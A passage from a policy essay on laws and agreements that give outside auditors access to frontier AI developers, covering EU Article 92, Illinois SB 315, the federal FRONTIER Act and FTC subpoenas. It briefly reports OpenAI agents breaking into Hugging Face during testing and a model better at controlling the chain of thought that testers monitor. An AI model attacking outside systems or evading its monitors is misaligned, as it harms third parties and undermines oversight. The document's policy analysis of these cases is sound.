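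FINRA is called a self-regulatory organization, but federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves most of its rules. FINRA's staff can demand a member's records, and a firm that refuses can lose its membership and, with it, most of its business. If AI companies formed a similar body by agreement alone, a member that disliked an inspection could leave and keep selling its models.

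The companies would also be writing their own rules, so they could set the standards at whatever they already do or make compliance too expensive for newcomers. Having an outside agency approve the rules reduces both dangers, but a self-regulatory body can still examine only what its authority covers. FINRA's examiners visited Bernard Madoff's brokerage regularly but missed his fraud, partly because he ran it through an advisory business that FINRA had no power to examine. An AI body whose authority covered only released models could miss a research prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

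### Hiring an auditor and owing access

The accord's signatories describe controls and audits as "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone", whether or not the law requires them, and expect outside assessment to help the public trust the technology. Any of them would now find it hard to argue that a developer's own reports are enough.

The companies have not, however, accepted a duty of access. That duty is owed to the people at risk, who could object if a company turned every qualified inspector away. Under the accord, the company chooses the auditor, writes the contract and sets the standard, and the findings go to its own directors. Similarly, the owner of the gas tank might promise the villagers that he will hire an engineer to tell his family whether the valves work as he intended. The villagers would be better off than before, particularly if the engineer was good, but they would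 still have no claim to an inspection that answered their own questions.

The difference between a duty of access and the accord would matter most if a company refused an auditor's request for a set of logs. Under a duty of access, the company would have to give the auditor another way to answer the question, or explain to the people at risk why no other way was safe. Under the accord, the auditor is only a supplier, so the company could settle the disagreement by narrowing the contract and would not have to tell anyone else about the logs.

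## Laws that require AI developers to admit auditors

Under the White House accord, a developer can narrow the contract if it dislikes an auditor's request. A law can prevent this if it specifies what the auditor may see and sets a penalty for refusal. The European Union already has such a law. Illinois has passed one under which audits begin in 2028, and a bill in Congress would create a national system. California and New York require developers to publish and report information, but not to admit outsiders.

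### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. *Article 92*, as published by the European Commission, lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model to check whether its developer is obeying the Act, but only if the information the office has already requested is not enough. The office can also evaluate a model, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of scientists, to investigate a systemic risk, which is roughly a danger to the public on a European scale. The power took effect on August 2, 2026, according to the online copy of *Article 92* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk.

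The European Commission's request for access must state its purpose, its reasons, a deadline and the fines for refusing, so the developer learns the scope much as it would from a warrant. Under the Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can include the weights, the source code, the computers that host the model and everything the developer's own employees can reach. This is close to the rule for resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. The Commission can also make a developer switch off any logging that would record the evaluators' work, so the tests stay secret.

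The Commission chooses who carries out the work, and the developer can only object to the choice. The Commission can use its own staff, members of the scientific panel or experts who answered an open call. When it judges an expert's independence, it must consider shared ownership and staff, as well as contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months.

These are strong powers, but nothing obliges the Commission to use them. Article 92 sets no schedule for evaluations, so a developer could go years without one, and it doesn't require the Commission to publish its findings. EU residents benefit only if officials choose to carry out an evaluation and then act on what they find.

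### A voluntary code with two exceptions

More routine outside testing in Europe depends on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. In a statement on a Future of Life Institute website, the code's drafters call it a "voluntary tool" for complying with the AI Act. Meta declined to sign it in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act, and the Commission can still evaluate its models.

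Companies that sign must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exceptions. A developer can skip the evaluators if its model is comparable to one already proven safe, or if it cannot secure any after reasonable efforts.

Both exceptions are sensible, but both could become too wide. The exception for comparable models avoids wasting scarce evaluators on trivial updates, but somebody has to decide that two models are comparable before an outsider has examined the new one. A new model can also improve in one respect while getting worse in another. GPT-6 Astra misbehaved less than its predecessor in several tests, but it was better at controlling its chain of thought, which testers rely on. The exception for developers who can't find a good evaluator could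 reward those whose terms are so poor that none accepts, unless the Commission refuses to call such offers reasonable.

Under the code, evaluators should get adequate access, which can include a model's internal activity, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. The code also uses the word "appropriate" without explaining what it means in practice, which is partly why Charnock and colleagues proposed their three levels of access. A developer and an evaluator could both read the code in good faith and disagree about whether three days with a model is enough.

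### Reports without inspection in California and New York

Neither California nor New York requires AI developers to undergo an independent audit, as the law firm Cooley (2026) points out. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state about "critical safety incidents". New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. An earlier version had an audit clause, but the final law does not.

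According to Goyal and colleagues, the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger mandatory reporting because SB 53 defines critical safety incidents narrowly, around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. OpenAI's agents attacked the company while OpenAI was testing them, and nobody was hurt.

A broader definition would have helped only after OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible, which took at least a week. Reporting deadlines generally run from when the developer learns of an incident. In Illinois, for example, a developer has 72 hours to report from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. A company that monitors its models poorly will therefore have less to report than a careful one, but an outside auditor can find the weak monitoring.

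### Illinois requires an annual audit

Illinois's SB 315 is the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later.

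The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a large developer to hire an auditor every year. The developer picks and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier AI safety.

The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the Act. Access to unredacted versions could matter a great deal, since METR could show what Anthropic's public risk report had left out only because it had read the private version. The developer may protect its secrets by requiring the auditor to work on its premises, take no notes and remove nothing. These are ordinary terms of managed access, but the ban on notes will make it hard to review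 long logs.

The main weakness is that the audit covers compliance with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, but the developer writes the framework. The framework must address ten subjects, from cybersecurity to the risks of using models internally, but the Act lets the developer set most of the thresholds. If a developer promises to review its agents' actions once a month, the auditor can confirm that it does so but has no duty to say that monthly reviews are far too infrequent.

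Auditors could still find many problems. Their report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge of safety have any real authority. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days, describing each redaction and giving the reason for it. It may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws.

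State officials receive the same redacted copy. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the full text. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected that officials might sometimes obtain one. Unless they do, only the auditor and the company that paid for the audit can compare the redacted copy with the original.

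### A federal bill with licensed verifiers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees that day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill would require large developers to commission a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois, with the auditor given access to staff, computer systems and documents.

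The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also require very large developers to hire an "independent verification organization", a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. This verifier's job is harder than the auditor's because it must judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, both for models it sells and for those it uses only internally. An auditor would check that the landlord follows his maintenance plan, while a verifier would check that the plan keeps the boiler from exploding.

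The bill defines "good enough" as safeguards that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Hansson rejected this kind of rule, which is based only on total benefit. A model could pass if it earned its users billions while exposing one region to serious danger. But a verifier could hardly apply Hansson's alternative, which would require tracing who benefits from a model and who bears its risks.

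Several of the bill's provisions deal with problems that the 2026 visits to OpenAI and Anthropic exposed:

- The verifier reports at least every six months and sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't edit it first.
- The report must describe any material limit on what the verifier could see.
- Federal officials can read the full text and the supporting material on request. If they think a redaction in the public version is too broad, the Commerce Department can review it against the original.
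- The department can order an extra assessment to reproduce an earlier finding, which resembles the repeat measurements that made auditors in Gujarat more honest.

If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the developer could ask for a fast hearing where the government would have to justify the order. These safeguards would be a considerable improvement on the export-control directive of June 2026, which had no published test for when Anthropic's models could return.

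The developer would still choose its verifier from among the licensed firms, as factories in Gujarat chose from qualified auditors under the old rules. The bill tries to deter verifiers from being lenient by requiring the department to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the fault and recommended a proper repair. A verifier would therefore have a reason to write down every weakness it found. But this deterrent works only if somebody later discovers the inadequacy, and the most serious failures may be discovered only through a disaster.

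Victims of such a disaster could rarely sue the verifier, because the bill gives licensed verifiers immunity unless wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Without some protection, few firms would risk assessing a technology that could cause losses larger than they are worth. But that doesn't justify full immunity for ordinary carelessness, since a cap on damages would limit a verifier's losses while still holding it liable.

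The bill's reporting rules would also cover more incidents than California's. A loss of control over a frontier model would count even if nobody died or was injured, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in.

### Documents and testimony without a new law

American officials can already force companies to hand over some inside information. In the summer of 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating whether Anthropic and OpenAI had broken consumer-protection law. It subpoenaed both companies, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). The agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding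 AI safety probe*, 2026).

Records and testimony are forms of outside-the-box access, and here the company can't choose the questions. An FTC lawyer who finds an internal warning that contradicts a public statement can ask an executive about it under oath, which METR could not do at OpenAI. The company can ask the agency to narrow a demand, and the agency needs a court order to enforce one.

But the FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, and a model can be dangerous even if its developer has deceived no one. A company that has made few safety claims also gives the agency less to check. And the FTC starts with a suspicion, whereas an annual audit covers companies that nobody suspects. An investigation like this one can therefore punish false assurances, but it can't replace regular inspection.

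### The price of refusing

A developer that wants to refuse an inspection will compare the penalty with the losses the inspection might cause. The penalties differ enormously, as the table shows for a company with annual revenue of $30 billion that refuses for a full year.

| | EU, Article 92 | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | Begins in 2028 | Bill | Bill |
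| Who chooses the outsider | The Commission | The developer | The developer | The developer, from licensed firms |
| How often | When the Commission decides | Yearly | Yearly | Continuously, with reports at least every six months |
| Who in government can read everything | The Commission | Nobody, by explicit right | Unclear | The Commerce Department and the Attorney General |
| Highest fine | $900 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $365 million | $365 million |

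The European figure is 3% of worldwide turnover, the maximum fine under the European Commission's *Article 101* for large companies that intentionally or negligently fail to provide access. The federal figures are based on an assumed fine of $1 million for each day of refusal. The bill's audit rules are inconsistent about what officials may read. One clause offers them only the redacted report, while another requires an unredacted copy of any publication a developer redacts.

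The Illinois fines are far too low. Under the law's penalty clause, the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, and only the state's attorney general can sue. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a fairly thorough audit would cost $1 million or more, so a developer could save money by skipping its first audit and paying the fine. A large developer would probably comply anyway, because a public lawsuit over a missing audit would embarrass it. Refusing to show the auditor one set of logs would attract much less attention, and the state could punish the refusal only by arguing that the company had not had an audit "as required".

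### Computing power and revenue decide who is covered

These laws apply based on computing power and, in some cases, company finances, rather than on whether a developer has sole control of its model. Illinois and the federal bill cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ (100 trillion trillion) operations. The EU presumes that a model has systemic risk at a tenth of that figure. Illinois further limits its audits to companies with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The federal bill uses both revenue and spending on AI over three years. It defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending, and a very large developer as one with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending.

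The combinations produce some odd results. Suppose that each of these four companies has trained a model above the computing threshold:

| Revenue last year | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI over three years | Illinois audit? | Federal audit? | Federal verifier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 billion | $14 billion | $12 billion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $400 million | $700 million | $3 billion | No | Yes | No |
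| $600 million | $900 million | $600 million | Yes | No | No |
| None | None | $15 billion | No | No | No |

The last company is the most troubling. It spends more than the others but sells nothing, so it has no customers who could test its models. It has complete control over the hazard, and neither system would require it to admit anyone. A wealthy laboratory that planned to sell nothing until it had built a very powerful AI system would fit this description. Congress could close the gap by covering any company that meets the spending threshold, whatever its revenue.

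Revenue indicates whether a company can afford an audit, not how dangerous its models are. Computing power is a better guide to danger because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. Officials can also set a computing threshold in advance without testing any models. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about a ninth as many in two years, well below the threshold. The federal bill instructs the Commerce Department to take such advances into account but doesn't let it lower the thresholds, only raise them.

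A direct test of danger would avoid this problem, but officials would need the results of something like an audit to know whether a model is dangerous enough to require one. They can instead use computing power to decide which developers to inspect and let the inspectors judge the risk. The EU's approach is similar. Its threshold identifies the models to watch, and a warning from scientists can then prompt an evaluation.

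All these laws cover open-weight developers that are large enough. The EU's Act exempts open models from some paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. Covering open-weight developers makes sense because they can keep their training records and unreleased models private. An auditor would need less help from them with the published model.

Under Article 92, the Commission may evaluate a model for compliance only if the information it has already gathered is insufficient. This condition comes closest to the moral argument for a duty of access, in which the tank owner had to admit an engineer only if less intrusive means were not enough.

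### Cost and the advantage to large firms

Industry critics have attacked the audits as too burdensome. One objected to the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft of the federal bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The financial burden is small. A $1 million audit would take 0.2% of the revenue of a company just above the Illinois threshold. For a very large developer that spent $10 billion on AI over three years, a verifier costing $5 million a year would add about 0.15%.

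The demand on staff time is the more serious burden. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that an embedded assessment may slow or displace other work, because the people who can explain a monitoring system usually also run it. They suggest standard contracts and a staff member to coordinate each visit. The American laws also don't require a company to complete its audit before releasing a model, so a slow auditor would not delay a launch.

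Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued for mandatory testing in June 2026. A legal requirement would appeal to a company that already admits evaluators, since it would also bind rivals that keep them out. Sceptics can fairly object that rules with fixed costs favour companies that already have lawyers, compliance staff and a working relationship with METR, but the thresholds address most of this objection. Representative Scott Franklin, another sponsor, says in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the bill covers "only the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models. A growing company's duties would still increase suddenly when it crossed a threshold, but by then it would have spent at least $1 billion on AI.

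### Too few people who can do the work

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access to its internal tools. If ten developers each needed a separate team of that size, they would need 60 experienced evaluators. That is a lot for this field. METR's first visit to Anthropic, in March, used one person and the investigation at OpenAI used three, and AI companies compete to hire anyone with the right skills.

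Rules on independence further reduce the number of eligible auditors. Someone who understands how a frontier developer works has probably worked for or with one. Under the European rules, the Commission has to consider an expert's recent contracts, though they aren't automatically disqualifying. Illinois bars any "financial interest" without explaining whether free use of a company's models counts. METR, the most experienced evaluator in the field, accepts such free use and could be disqualified if it does count.

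Legislators have mostly dealt with the shortage of auditors by delaying audit requirements. Illinois left almost 18 months between the signing of its law and the first audits. The federal bill would require developers to hire a verifier only from one year after the Commerce Department licenses one that can take on a client. It would also let verifiers subcontract specialised work and have the Government Accountability Office report each year on whether there are enough verifiers.

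Some delay is reasonable, because unqualified inspectors can be worse than none if they give false reassurance. The inspectors at Davis-Besse had excellent access but did not recognise corrosion. However, firms won't train many evaluators until developers have to hire them, so a law that applies only once there are enough evaluators might never take effect. A fixed date, such as the one in Illinois, gives firms a reason to start hiring.

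### No settled standard to audit against

Illinois requires audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but no such standards exist for the safety of frontier models. Financial auditors, by comparison, can check a company's accounts against detailed rules that took decades to develop. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that most standards for managing AI risk date from before frontier models and concern narrower systems. It also reports that rapid technical change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus, and that emerging safety practices sometimes conflict with established risk management.

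Illinois partly avoids the difficulty by having auditors check whether a company follows its own framework. This is much easier to do reliably, since two auditors are likely to agree on whether a promised test took place. But it also risks becoming the kind of ritual Michael Power described.

The federal bill would instead let verifiers propose their own tests, which the Commerce Department would have to approve before granting a licence. Fathom, an organisation that promotes such verifiers and says it developed the idea, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than legislators can amend a statute. That is plausible if they compete to find more faults, but as long as developers choose the verifier, they may also compete to find fewer. The department would therefore need to compare verifiers' results on the same model periodically, which its power to order repeat assessments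 would allow.

Even supporters accept that the science is immature. A writer from Fathom concedes in *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, that "we're nowhere near the science serious oversight needs". This is a good reason not to treat a clean report as proof of safety, but a weaker reason to postpone audits, because many useful checks don't depend on unsolved science. An auditor can already find out whether a company's monitors cover all its agents, whether staff read the warnings and whether a published test result matches the internal one. Evaluators also need access to real systems to develop better methods, just as engineers learned about reactor corrosion by inspecting reactors.

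### Conflict between states

A developer that sells its models nationwide so far faces one audit, though in theory it could face 50 different ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as versions of the same template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. Illinois also stops its cities from adding their own rules, and it would let developers comply by following a federal law if that law's audit and incident reporting requirements were at least roughly as strict.

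States could still adopt different requirements. A bill in Massachusetts would require evaluations every four months. The shorter interval has some merit. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 by November, so an annual audit might not have covered the first model until after the second was released. A developer could meet both states' requirements with one continuous assessment if each state accepted the same evaluators and reports. Otherwise, it would have to give several teams access to its most sensitive systems, which would increase the risk of a leak.

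The FRONTIER Act would prevent states from imposing new duties of this kind on AI developers. Its sponsors say in their summary that the clause is aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. A single set of rules would be simpler, and the federal verifiers would have a broader task than the auditors in Illinois. But the companies' yearly audits would begin up to a year after the bill became law, and the verifiers would start only once the Commerce Department had licensed one. If the department were slow to issue licences, the country's largest developers could be left with no outside judgment of whether their safeguards were adequate, and states could no longer require one. Congress could prevent this by letting state audit laws stand until the first federal verifier had begun work.
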